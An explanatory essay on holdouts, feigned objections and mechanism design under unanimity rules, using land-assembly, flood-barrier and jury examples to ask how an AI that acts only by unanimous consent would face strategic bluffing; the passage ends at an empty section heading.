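# Strategic Holdouts and Feigned Objections When an AI May Act Only by Unanimous Consent

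## What is a holdout, and why would an AI wait for everyone's consent?

A holdout is someone who tries to get better terms by withholding consent that others need. Economists and lawyers mostly study the problem in land assembly. A developer wants to build a road or a shopping centre across several plots, each with a different owner, and needs all of them, so any owner can stop the project by refusing to sell. An owner who realises this can ask for far more than the plot is worth to them, because the developer will weigh the asking price against the value of the whole project.

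An artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty if its designers allowed it to act only when nobody objects. Anyone could stop it, and anyone who expected something in return for standing aside would have a reason to object, even if the plan did them no harm.

### Buying every plot

Suppose a developer wants two plots, and neither owner will sell for less than 100. The two plots together are worth 300 to the developer, but one alone is worth only 60. Miceli and Segerson (2011) analyzed this kind of purchase in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*. In their model, the developer buys the plots one after the other, every sale is final, everyone knows all the values, and the developer and each seller split the gain from their deal equally.

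The developer has already paid for the first plot when it bargains with the second owner. A deal now brings the developer 300, and failure leaves it with a single plot worth 60. The second sale therefore creates a gain of 300 − 60 − 100 = 140, and the second owner gets half of that on top of the 100, for a price of 170. The first owner and the developer foresee this price, which leaves them only 300 − 170 − 100 = 30 to share, so the first owner sells for 115. In symbols, if V is the value of the assembled land, R the least each owner will take and v the value of a single plot to the developer, the second owner gets (V − v + R)/2 and the first gets (V + v + R)/4. The assembled land is worth 100 more than the two owners' minimum prices combined, and the last owner to sign gets 70 of that gain.

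If the project is worth only 230, the second owner can still get 135, which leaves 95 for a first owner who will not sell below 100. The developer foresees this and never starts, so a project worth 30 more than the land is lost without anyone having lied.

Owners can also choose when to sell. An earlier paper, *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2006), models two owners who can bargain now or later. With the figures from the 300 project and a delay that costs the developer 10, each owner gets about 133 if both sell now and 130 if both wait. If only one waits, that owner gets 165, and the one who sold early does worst of all. So both wait, and each gets slightly less than if both had sold now.

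Real projects can involve far more than two sellers. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) describes the Colombian government's attempts to gather land for housing and infrastructure, where hundreds of sellers had to consent and many demanded a disproportionate share of the gain.

The developer in all these cases faces a unanimity rule, under which a change goes ahead only if everyone entitled to a say accepts it. Each of them has a veto, the power to keep the status quo by refusing. The status quo is what happens without an agreement, which here means the owners keep their land. An owner's reservation value is the least they would have to receive to be no worse off than under the status quo, which is 100 in the example. A concession is a payment or change of plan offered to win someone's consent.

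Suppose a homeowner has a reservation value of 100. If she turns down 80, her objection is sincere, because by her own values the sale would leave her worse off. If she turns down 80 and says she could not possibly take less than 200, her objection is real but inflated. If she turns down 130, citing her attachment to the house, but would take the money if she believed it was the last offer, her objection is feigned. Inflated and feigned objections are both strategic, because she makes them for what she might gain. They are hard for others to detect because her reservation value is private information, which she knows and they cannot observe.

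Writers on land assembly do not always distinguish these cases. Miceli and Segerson report that the legal scholar Steven Shavell calls owners who want no more than their true valuation "honest holdouts", as opposed to strategic ones. An honest holdout is a sincere objector, and a large enough project will nearly always meet one. Kominers and Weyl imagine a buyer who needs 100 plots and makes offers so generous that each owner, independently, accepts with probability 0.95. The chance that all 100 accept is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. So when many people hold vetoes, a blocked project is weak evidence that anyone was bluffing. Experiments and sales records are needed to show how much bluffing adds to the losses.

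### The case for unanimity, and its price

A unanimity rule is easy to exploit, but there is a strong argument for it. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made that argument in an essay later published in English as *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958). When a parliament decides by majority, the majority can vote for spending it likes and make people who get nothing from it pay part of the bill. Wicksell wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and to require something close to unanimity. Anyone who thought the benefit smaller than their share of the tax would vote no, so a measure that passed would leave nearly everyone no worse off by their own reckoning.

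Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, credits Wicksell with showing how to apply this test to the state, which Vilfredo Pareto himself had not thought possible. However, Wicksell assumed as a condition that the distribution of income was just to begin with. A veto protects whatever its holder already has, deserved or not, so the fairness of the result depends on the fairness of the starting point.

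The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned the idea into a general theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which is available on Econlib. (The *Award ceremony speech* for Buchanan's later Nobel Prize in economics dates his work on unanimity to 1949 and names Wicksell as the inspiration.) They asked which rule a person would choose without knowing which side of future decisions they would be on. Such a person risks, among other things, harm from other people's decisions, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These costs shrink as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero only under unanimity, since nobody will knowingly consent to an uncompensated loss.

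The unanimity rule is less restrictive than it first looks, because a plan that hurts some people can still pass if those who gain can pay those who lose. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock describe a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. The factory's owners would veto an order to install a filter at their own expense. But if the smoke does more harm than the filter costs, the neighbours can pay for the filter and still come out ahead, so everyone can agree.

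The other cost is that of reaching agreement, which Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged as a weakness of the unanimity rule. Under majority voting, if one member asks for too much, the others can turn to somebody else, but under unanimity they need every member. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, also on Econlib, describes each voter as having a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent, so each can try to get the entire benefit of the agreement for himself. This rewards members who are stubborn or seem unreasonable, and in sizable groups the costs of bargaining "might approach infinity".

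Requiring slightly less than unanimity can make holding out much less attractive. Buchanan and Tullock write in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, from the same book on Econlib, that some American towns let any 20 per cent of the property owners in an area block an exception to the zoning rules, so at least four-fifths must consent. A stubborn owner who has been offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because the protest will fail unless enough neighbours join in.

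The two authors are less consistent on whether unanimous bargaining fails or merely wastes time and effort. In one chapter they call agreement in a large group almost impossible. In another they argue that rational people will eventually agree, since they all stand to gain from a deal, and that the real loss is in the haggling. The 230 project above suggests that the more pessimistic view is sometimes right, since a worthwhile deal can fail even when everyone is rational and all the values are public.

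Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a sensible person would accept less than unanimity for most public business. They made an exception for decisions that could severely harm someone, such as changes to established property rights, where the protection may be worth a great deal of bargaining. The political scientist Rae (1975) rejected the ideal of unanimity and argued that fully consensual decisions are logically impossible, because people are always vulnerable to the authority of others. In the land case, for example, an owner who vetoes a flood wall also makes a decision for the neighbours who wanted it.

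### From constitutions to AI

If all that mattered were keeping bargaining to a minimum, dictatorship would be the best rule, as Buchanan and Tullock point out, because one person decides and nobody haggles. But the dictator may harm the others, who cannot stop him. An AI far more capable than people would be a greater worry, since it could impose its choices on everyone, perhaps irreversibly. By the reasoning of *The Calculus of Consent*, people would want something close to a veto over such power.

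Some proposals for such an AI confine it to what people's values jointly support. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective, as opposed to what they now say they want. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade because you think the friend would have asked for it had they known. The AI would similarly work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act to whatever extent "most existing humans", so extrapolated,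 would predictably want the same things, and leave matters alone where their wishes diverged. To adapt one of his cases, the AI should stop a hostile machine from killing people, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them.

Yudkowsky would include everyone because programming in only one's own values, or one's friends' values, would treat everyone else badly and give them a reason to fight over the controls. People who disagree about what is right might still agree on a procedure for finding out. He does not recommend the scheme for a first attempt at advanced AI because he thinks it is much too hard to get right.

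The proposal requires wide agreement, though it is often loosely described as acting only on what all of humanity agrees to. Nobody casts a vote or holds a formal veto. It also differs from majority rule, because Yudkowsky allows a few people with a strong extrapolated preference to outweigh many with a weak one. He expects that a small group firmly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it. Nobody could gain by exaggerating if the AI could read how strongly people feel directly from their minds, but if it had to rely even partly on what they told it, those who cared a little would have a reason to pretend they cared a lot.

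Letting an AI act only when nobody objects is a stricter and simpler arrangement. It requires the agreement of all people rather than most, and it goes by what they say. If the fallback is the status quo, a veto can do nothing worse than leave things as they are. A looser negotiation might lack that safeguard. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's warning about schemes that hand control to a randomly chosen person if talks fail. Under such a scheme, a tiny minority who sincerely wanted others to suffer could demand enormous concessions in return for restraint.

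### One barrier and one farmer

A small example shows the incentive. An AI may build a flood barrier worth 100 to a town, but only if the one farmer who lives upstream consents. Depending on how the water settles on the land, the barrier will bring the farmer either a gain of 10 or a loss of 30. The two cases are equally likely, and only the farmer knows which is true. All figures are in the same units of money, and the status quo counts as zero for everybody.

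The barrier is worth building either way, since the total benefit is 100 + 10 = 110 if the farmer gains and 100 − 30 = 70 if the farmer loses. A farmer who gains would consent without payment, but one who loses has a reservation value of 30 and will sincerely object to any smaller payment. Suppose the AI accepts whatever loss the farmer reports and has the town pay that amount.

| The farmer's true position | What the farmer says | Payment from the town | Farmer ends with | Town ends with |
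|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 10 | Consents | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Gains 10 | Claims to lose 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Loses 30 | Claims to lose 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Loses 30 | Claims to lose 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

The farmer who gains 10 can consent honestly and keep the 10, or feign an objection, collect 30, and end with 40. The farmer who really loses 30 can also benefit from lying, by claiming a loss of 50 and ending 20 ahead.

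In this simple case the lie wastes nothing. It moves 30 from the town to the farmer, but the barrier is still built and the total benefit is still 110. The town comes out ahead at any payment below 100, so it has good reason to pay rather than lose the barrier. But if the farmer asks for more than the town will pay, the barrier isn't built and a benefit of 70 or 110 is lost. If the AI tries to prevent this by refusing claims it suspects are false, it may refuse a sincere farmer, because a farmer who feigns a loss of 30 makes the same claim as one who would suffer it. A sincere farmer whose claim is refused has every reason to use the veto.

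## When does a person with a veto have no reason to lie?

A veto alone gives nobody a reason to lie. Suppose the AI in the flood example offers the farmer no payment and asks only whether the barrier may go ahead, and a no is final. The farmer does best by answering honestly, because objecting to a barrier that would gain him 10 forfeits the gain, and consenting to one that would lose him 30 brings about the loss.

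With any number of voters, no one has a reason to lie as long as each knows what the plan is worth to them. If anyone else refuses, the plan fails whatever a given voter says, so she loses nothing by being honest. If all the others accept, her vote decides the outcome, and an honest vote gets her the one she prefers. Honesty is at least as good as lying in both cases, so she does not have to guess how the others will vote.

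Economists call a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and, where allowed, payments a mechanism. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A single, final vote under the unanimity rule is strategy-proof because a false no can only block something the voter wants. The farmer gained from feigning a loss earlier because it won him a concession, not because of the veto itself. If he expects the AI to make a better offer after a refusal, the vote is not really final and the argument no longer applies.

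Even honest voting blocks the barrier half the time, because the farmer really would lose 30 and so refuses, although the barrier would bring a total benefit of 70. The vote yields an average benefit of 55, whereas building the barrier every time would yield 90.

### Payments fixed in advance

The AI could avoid that loss by making the farmer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 30 from the town. A farmer who gains from the barrier accepts, and one who loses 30 from it breaks even and has no reason to refuse. The town keeps 70. The farmer cannot profit from lying, because nothing he says changes the amount.

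Rules of this kind turn out to be almost the only ones available. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, studied choices between the status quo and one alternative, where the money value of the change to each person is private information. They looked for mechanisms that meet four conditions:

- The mechanism is strategy-proof.
- It needs no outside subsidy. Money may leave the group, but members cannot receive more in total than they pay in.
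- Participation is voluntary, meaning that nobody ever ends up worse off than under the status quo. This is the formal counterpart of a veto.
- No other strategy-proof mechanism without a subsidy dominates it. One mechanism dominates another if it leaves everyone at least as well off in every case and someone better off in at least one.

All the mechanisms that meet these conditions work the same way. Before anyone reports anything, the designer sets a payment δᵢ for each person i, positive if they pay and negative if they receive money. The payments sum to zero. The change is worth θᵢ to person i, and it goes ahead only when θᵢ ≥ δᵢ for every person. Each person then pays δᵢ. Otherwise the status quo continues and no money changes hands. In the flood example, the town's δ is 30 and the farmer's is −30.

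The only list of payments that treats everyone alike is all zeros, which is the plain unanimity rule. Any other list favours somebody, since swapping the town's position with the farmer's would change the result, and also favours the status quo. If the barrier were worth 10 each to the town and the farmer, for example, the town would refuse to pay 30 for it, and a plan both wanted would fail.

Unequal payments may be fair if they reflect something people can check. Athanasiou and Valletta give the example of business partners who are thinking of dissolving their firm. One of them has lent the firm money and asks to be repaid first. The partners can verify the debt from the records, so it does not depend on how strongly she claims to feel about the firm.

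### Why payments cannot follow what people say

The scheme cannot adjust a person's payment to her own report, because among all the reports that lead to the same decision, she would choose the one that paid her the most. The AI also cannot pay people when the plan fails. If participation is voluntary, nobody can be made to lose money on a failed plan, so there is nobody to fund such payments.

That leaves payments that depend on what other people report. Suppose the AI does not know the barrier's value to the town either. It decides to offer the farmer 20 if the town reports a benefit of at least 50, and 30 if the town reports at least 100. To give the town no reason to lie, the AI must charge the town the lowest benefit it could have reported and still got the barrier, which is 50 if the farmer would accept 20 and 100 if the farmer needs 30.

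| Benefit to the town | Effect on the farmer | Town pays | Farmer receives | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Gains 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 120 | Loses 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 60 | Gains 10 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 60 | Loses 30 | No barrier | No barrier | 0 |

The scheme gives no one a reason to lie, but it wastes money because the AI has to send what is left over outside the group. Returning it to the town or the farmer would give one of them a reason to misreport. A flat payment of 30 from the town to the farmer is better in every row. The town never pays more than before, the farmer never receives less, and the barrier goes ahead even in the last case.

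The general proof rests on the same point. The more the others say they want a change, the less a person has to pay for it, or the more she receives. When everyone is very enthusiastic, they all get their best terms at once, and without a subsidy the money collected must still cover the costs. In every other case people can only pay more or receive less, and the extra money is wasted. The designer can therefore fix the payments in advance, on terms at least as good for each person as her best ones. A weaker standard, under which honesty need only be best when others are honest too, gives a designer more options.

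Fixed payments have a serious drawback: the AI has to choose them before it knows what people need. A payment of 30 works for one farmer because he never loses more than that. Paying 30 to each of four upstream farmers would cost 120, and the town would refuse even if all four stood to gain.

Abolishing the veto would not necessarily bring back flexible payments. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner looked for the strategy-proof rule that maximizes total welfare while treating committee members alike, counting any money that leaves the committee as a loss. For a broad class of preferences, the best rule uses no payments and decides by qualified majority, where a set share of members must agree.

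### Three or more options

The honest vote described above is between one plan and the status quo. When there are several plans, a false objection can benefit the objector even if no money is involved. Suppose the AI first proposes a barrier on the east bank, then one on the west bank if anyone objects, and gives up if anyone objects to that too. A farmer who would accept either site but prefers the west bank can feign an objection to the east bank to seek a concession, in this case a change of plan.

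No ordering of the proposals can remove the incentive to lie in every case. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved independently in the 1970s by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, covers rules that use neither payments nor chance. If such a rule can select any of three or more options, and people may rank those options in any order, it can be strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. Vetoes rule out a dictator, since anyone else could block his favourite. So an AI that gives everyone a veto and chooses among two or more possible changes must expect that someone will sometimes gain by lying, unless it knows something about how people rank the options.

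Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) studied an exception. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as the possible heights of a barrier. Each person has a favourite height and likes other heights less the further they are above or below it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black showed in 1948 that choosing the median of people's favourites is strategy-proof.

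Another rule on the same line also preserves the veto. The AI moves only as far from the status quo as the most reluctant person wants. Suppose the status quo is 0, meaning no barrier, and three people's favourite heights are 3, 5 and 8 feet. The AI builds a barrier of 3 feet. The person who wanted 3 has nothing to gain by lying. The person who wanted 5 would like a higher barrier, but naming 8 leaves the lowest figure at 3, and naming 2 lowers the barrier to 2 feet. In general, the person who wants the lowest barrier gets it, and anyone else can change the result only by moving it further from their own favourite.

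The rule also leaves nobody worse off than under the status quo. A height of 3 feet lies between 0 and each of the other two people's favourite heights, so both prefer it to no barrier. Anyone who wants no barrier can say 0 and stop the project.

Moulin showed that this rule and Black's belong to the same family. He considered rules that ask people only for their favourites, treat them all alike, and never choose an option when everyone would prefer another. With n people, every such strategy-proof rule adds n − 1 fixed points, later called phantom voters, to the people's favourites and takes the median of the whole list. If both phantom voters in the example are at 0, the list is 0, 0, 3, 5, 8, and the median is 3. If one is at the bottom of the scale and the other at the top, the median is 5, as under Black's rule. But someone whose favourite is 3 might prefer no barrier to one of 5 feet,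 so Black's rule can override a veto.

The most reluctant person's rule ignores how much people care. The person who named 3 might hardly mind a barrier of 5 feet, while the other two might badly need the extra protection. The AI cannot take this into account, because people would then have a reason to exaggerate. It also cannot let the others pay the reluctant person for two more feet, because that would again reward holding out. In a larger group, someone's favourite height is more likely to be close to 0.

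The exception is useful only if preferences have this shape. It suits the height of a barrier better than the site of a prison, which most people want as far away as possible. It can cover plans with more than one feature, because *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to several dimensions when people's preferences on each do not depend on the others. It also applies when engineers can build only a few standard heights, because *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) establishes versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line.

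### When people with doubts vote yes

These results all assume that people know what a plan is worth to them. Sometimes people want the same thing but have different evidence about how to get it. For example, the residents of a town might all want a barrier as long as the ground can support it, but each might have seen a different part of the ground. A resident with doubts may then have a reason to hide them and vote yes.

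Economists usually study this problem with juries. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example with three jurors who can convict only if all of them vote guilty. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time. Each wants to convict only if the chance of guilt is above 70 per cent.

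Suppose a juror's evidence points to innocence, and the other two jurors vote according to their own evidence. Her vote matters only if both of them vote guilty, so she should vote as though both have seen evidence of guilt. One of their two pieces cancels out hers, and the other leaves an 80 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. She therefore votes to convict, although the chance of guilt based on her evidence alone is only 20 per cent.

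If all doubters always voted guilty, nobody could learn anything from a guilty vote, and doubters would have no reason to defer to one another. In the example's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own vote, doubters vote guilty about 8 per cent of the time. This raises the chance of convicting an innocent defendant from 0.8 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

The effect can be worse in larger groups. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found that under unanimity, a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant, and that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely. With 12 jurors who want to be 90 per cent sure of guilt before convicting, simple majority rule leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds.

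*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an experiment with groups of three and six, in which many subjects under the unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed the other way. Individual votes roughly matched the theory's predictions, but group decisions matched them less well.

The simplest remedy is to let people talk before they vote. If their aims are similar enough, they have good reason to share what they know, and the voting rule hardly matters. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) bases its case for unanimity on such discussion and on the possibility of mistrials. When a split jury leads to a new trial, a single juror can block a unanimous acquittal as well as a conviction. She can no longer assume that her vote matters only when the others believe the defendant is guilty, so honest voting can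 again be her best choice.

Another remedy is to let people express doubts without blocking the plan. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared ordinary unanimity with a rule that lets each person vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. Under the second rule, a plan passes if a majority votes yes and nobody casts a veto. When evidence for and against the plan was equally reliable, groups using this rule made about a third as many mistakes, mainly because they rejected fewer good plans. When a single piece of negative evidence was strong enough to settle the matter, the two rules did about equally well. The wording of the options also affected the results. An AI that needed unanimous consent could likewise ask people for their doubts separately from their permission.

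### Better proposals under unanimity

The jury results assume that the question put to the vote is fixed. Outside a courtroom, somebody usually chooses the proposal, and may choose a more generous one if everyone has to agree. Bond and Eraslan (2007) used this point to defend unanimity in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*.

In the main example, the owner of an indebted firm offers its many creditors a share of its future income, which is equally likely to be 100 or 200. Each creditor has some private evidence about which it will be. If they accept, the owner keeps the rest of the income and gets a benefit worth 120 from continuing to run the firm. If they refuse, they close the firm and get 100, and the owner gets only the value of his next best alternative.

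Under majority rule, a large group of creditors votes as if it knew the firm's true prospects. The owner can offer half the income, which they accept only if the income will be 200, or all of it, which they always accept. If his alternative is worth more than 20, he offers half, and the creditors end up with 100 whether they accept or not. Under unanimity, he offers three-quarters, and every creditor accepts, even those with bad news. Accepting is a mistake when the income turns out to be 100, because they get only 75. But they get 150 when it is 200, so they average 112.5.

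The owner also does better under unanimity, where he gets 157.5 on average, unless his alternative is worth more than 95. So both sides prefer unanimity if his alternative is worth between 20 and 95. If it is worth less than 20, he would offer all the income under majority rule, and the creditors would average 150. In the published version, Bond and Eraslan (2010) also apply their results to jury trials.

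This defence of unanimity only partly applies to an AI that needs everyone's consent. The proofs cover large groups whose members want nearly the same thing, whereas the farmer and the town want different things from the barrier. In the proofs, the proposer also gets only one chance, so a creditor who refuses cannot hope for a better offer.

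## How does a false objection win concessions?

A false objection is worthwhile when a better offer may follow it. Suppose the AI in the flood example first proposes the barrier with no payment to the farmer. If he refuses, the talks continue with probability d, and the AI then offers him 30 from the town. Otherwise the talks end, perhaps because the town has lost patience, and the status quo remains.

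A farmer who would gain 10 from the barrier can secure that gain by accepting at once. If he refuses, he has a chance d of getting both the barrier and the payment, together worth 40 to him. Refusing is worth 40d on average, so he does better to refuse whenever d is above one quarter. If the talks have an even chance of continuing, for example, honesty gets him 10 and a false objection gets him 20 on average. A farmer who would lose 30 refuses the first proposal whatever d is. An AI that searches more patiently for terms everyone can accept therefore encourages more bluffing.

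If the first offer is also the last, d is zero and bluffing is pointless. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives a small illustration. Copies of a language model represented three groups, were told to get the most for their own group, and voted on a single final offer under a unanimity rule. In the paper's last experiment, they approved all 37 offers that helped every group. Each of the other 83 offers would have made one group lose points, and that group's representative vetoed it every time. The voters could see what each offer was worth to their own group and could gain nothing from a false no, so the result is weak evidence about whether language models would bluff when they could benefit from it.

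### Why the AI gives in

The farmer's bluff works only if the AI raises its offer. When d is above one quarter, both kinds of farmer refuse the first proposal, so the AI learns nothing from a refusal and still sees an even chance that the farmer is bluffing. If it offers nothing again, only a farmer who gains will accept, and the town gets 50 on average. If it offers 30, both kinds will accept and the town keeps 70 for certain, so the AI pays.

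The AI would have even more reason to pay if some of the farmers who gain were honest, because a refusal would then be more likely to come from a farmer with a real loss.

Holding firm is better for the town only if the chance of a real loss is below 30 per cent, and even then some farmers bluff. Suppose only one farmer in five would lose from the barrier. If all the others bluffed, the AI would offer nothing the second time, so bluffing would not be worthwhile. But if none of them bluffed, the AI would believe every refusal and pay 30, which would make bluffing worthwhile again. In equilibrium, therefore, only some of them bluff. When the talks have an even chance of continuing, about 58 per cent of the farmers who gain refuse the first proposal, which makes seven in ten refusals false. If the talks do continue, the AI raises its offer a third of the time.

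In the earlier version of the example, the farmer's lie only moved money from the town to him, but here it can also stop the barrier from being built. If both kinds of farmer are equally common and the talks have an even chance of continuing, half of all barriers are never built when farmers bluff. If the farmers who gain had accepted at once, only a quarter would have gone unbuilt.

The town would do better if the AI opened with the fixed offer of 30 described earlier, which always leaves the town 70. If the AI opens with nothing, the town averages 70d when the farmer bluffs, and less than 60 when d is too low for bluffing to be worthwhile. But with the fixed offer, a farmer who gains collects 30 without objecting, because the AI cannot tell him from one who loses. The AI could instead announce that its first offer is final, if people would believe it, but that policy has drawbacks too.

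### What a refusal reveals

When several people vote, the reward for a false objection depends on how many of them have to agree. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, compared unanimity with majority rule. In their model, one proposer seeks votes from two responders and can make at most two proposals. If the first fails, the talks may collapse. Each responder privately knows how much he would keep without an agreement, and that amount is equally likely to be low or high.

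For example, a developer has a project worth 100 that needs two plots of land. Each owner values his plot at either 10 or 40, and the talks have an even chance of continuing after a refusal. Under unanimity, both owners must accept. Under majority rule, the developer needs only one owner to accept, and the other must give up his plot for whatever the proposal pays him, which may be nothing.

What the owners do in the first round depends on what they expect in the second. The second proposal is the last, so an owner accepts it if it pays at least what his plot is worth to him. Under unanimity, a developer who has learned nothing about the owners has three serious options:

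- She can offer 40 to both owners, which leaves her 20 for certain.
- She can offer 40 to one and 10 to the other. This leaves her 50 if it passes, which happens half the time, so she averages 25.
- She can offer 10 to both. This leaves her 80 but passes only a quarter of the time, so she averages 20.

The developer does best by offering 40 to one owner and 10 to the other, and she will offer the 40 to whichever owner she thinks is more likely to need it. An owner who refused in the first round seems more likely to need it than one who accepted. Economists call an action signalling when it changes what others believe about something they cannot observe. Under unanimity, an owner with a plot worth 10 wants the developer to think it is worth 40, because she cannot go ahead without him.

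Under majority rule, the same impression hurts him. The developer needs only one owner to agree, so if the first one she approaches refuses, she can turn to the other and leave him with nothing.

These expectations affect the first offer. In the 2024 working paper of the same name, Piazolo and Vanberg derive the proposer's best strategy under each rule. With the figures above, that strategy gives the following results.

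| | Unanimity | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | 40 to one owner, 17.5 to the other | 20 to one owner, nothing to the other |
| Chance that it passes | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the project never happens | 37.5% | 0% |
| Developer's average gain | 27.5 | 80 |

Under unanimity, the owner who gets the smaller offer will not take less than 17.5, even if his plot is worth only 10. If he refuses, there is an even chance that the talks collapse and he keeps a plot worth 10. If they continue, the developer will offer him 40 and try to buy the other owner's plot for 10. That works half the time, so he can expect 25 on average. Refusing is therefore worth 17.5 to him, the average of 10 and 25, so the developer has to offer him 7.5 more than his plot is worth to keep him from pretending to object.

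If his plot is worth 40, he refuses the 17.5, and that refusal is sincere, as is every other refusal in this example. The developer has already paid enough to satisfy an owner who might have bluffed, so the only owners who turn her down are those she has offered less than their land is worth to them. The project fails because she gambles that one owner's plot is worth only 10, since treating both as worth 40 would leave her just 20. The possibility of feigned objections raised the price of agreement, even though nobody feigned one.

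Majority rule avoids the delay by making owners afraid to refuse. An owner with a plot worth 40 accepts 20, because if he refuses, he is equally likely to keep the plot or lose it for nothing. The other owner gets nothing. The project always goes ahead, but neither owner is assured of ending up as well off as he was before it.

The chance that the talks continue affects owners' prices in opposite ways under the two rules. Under unanimity, as that chance rises from zero towards certainty, the price of the owner with the cheaper plot rises from 10 towards 25 if he expects the other owner to accept. Under majority rule, the same increase lowers the price of an owner with a plot worth 40 from 40 towards zero.

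Under unanimity, accepting an offer can also hurt an owner. If the other owner blocks the deal, the one who accepted has shown that he will settle for little and can expect a worse offer next time. In the example, an owner with a plot worth 10 would accept 17.5 if he were sure the other would accept too. But if he thought the other would accept only when the other's plot was also worth 10, he would hold out for the full 40. This is partly why the developer pays one owner the full price. The second owner then knows that his yes will complete the deal, so the developer will have no later chance to use it against him. Piazolo and Vanberg suggest that a proposer in a larger group might likewise make generous offers to some people so that the rest will accept less, but they did not analyze that case.

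Requiring unanimity does not always cause delay. If the more valuable plots were worth 30 instead of 40, the developer would immediately offer both owners 30 and keep 40. In general, she pays both owners the high price when the gap between the high and low values is less than a third of what she would have left from the project after paying both owners the low price. With a low value of 10, that limit is about 27. The AI in the flood example should likewise pay 30 immediately, because a certain deal is worth more to the town than the chance of a cheaper one.

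Piazolo and Vanberg conclude that delay and failure are more likely under unanimity except in very restrictive conditions. Their comparison assumes that agreement is always worthwhile, which they acknowledge is restrictive. The high value must be less than half the value of the project, so there is always enough to compensate both responders. If each plot could be worth 60 to its owner, some refusals would stop projects that did more harm than good, and the fact that projects always go ahead under majority rule would no longer be an advantage. The model also has only two possible values and two rounds, and the same person makes both proposals. Where it allows several equilibria, Piazolo and Vanberg choose the one in which the first proposal is most likely to pass.

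### Imitating stubborn people

Even if the AI knew exactly what the barrier was worth to the farmer, it might not know whether he would ever back down. Some people refuse a deal they consider poor even when it would leave them better off, and others can benefit by acting like them.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied two people who must agree on how to divide a sum of money. Each might be a stubborn type who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Both know what a deal is worth to the other side, but not whether the other side is stubborn. An ordinary bargainer imitates a stubborn one because, when offers are frequent, if he shows any flexibility, the other person knows that waiting a little longer will bring a full concession.

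The result is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in. Suppose two people are dividing 100 and both demand 60. One person in ten is truly stubborn, and each month of delay reduces the value of any payoff by 5 per cent. Someone who gives in now gets 40, so waiting another month loses 2, but if the other person gives in during that month, the one who waited gets 60, a gain of 20. In equilibrium, giving in and waiting must be equally good, so each flexible person gives in at a rate that makes the other's chance of winning about 10 per cent a month. In general, if person i demands a share αᵢ and discounts the future at a rate rᵢ, person j must give in at the rate λⱼ = rᵢ(1 − αⱼ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

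The longer someone holds out, the more likely it is that they really are stubborn. After about 23 months, all the flexible people have given in, so any two people still bargaining are both stubborn and will never agree. This happens in only one case in a hundred. Delay does more damage than these deadlocks. A flexible person averages 40, no more than they would have had by giving in on the first day, and more than 20 of the original 100 is wasted.

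Such waste is not inevitable. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *Reputational Bargaining* that a smaller demand strengthens a bargainer's position, because the other side then has more to lose by waiting. Abreu and Gul found that delay disappears as stubborn people become very rare, provided people can choose from a wide enough range of demands. Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a variant by Kambe in which everyone starts flexible but may become unable to back down from their first demand. In that model, people make compatible demands and agree at once.

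There is some evidence that people imitate stubborn bargainers. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, observed this in a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model. The incentive to imitate them depends on the power to block an agreement, which each person has when only two are bargaining. Piazolo and Vanberg cite a 2023 paper by Ma in which the incentive disappears when three people bargain under majority rule, because the other two can leave a stubborn person out.

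### Binding oneself without lying

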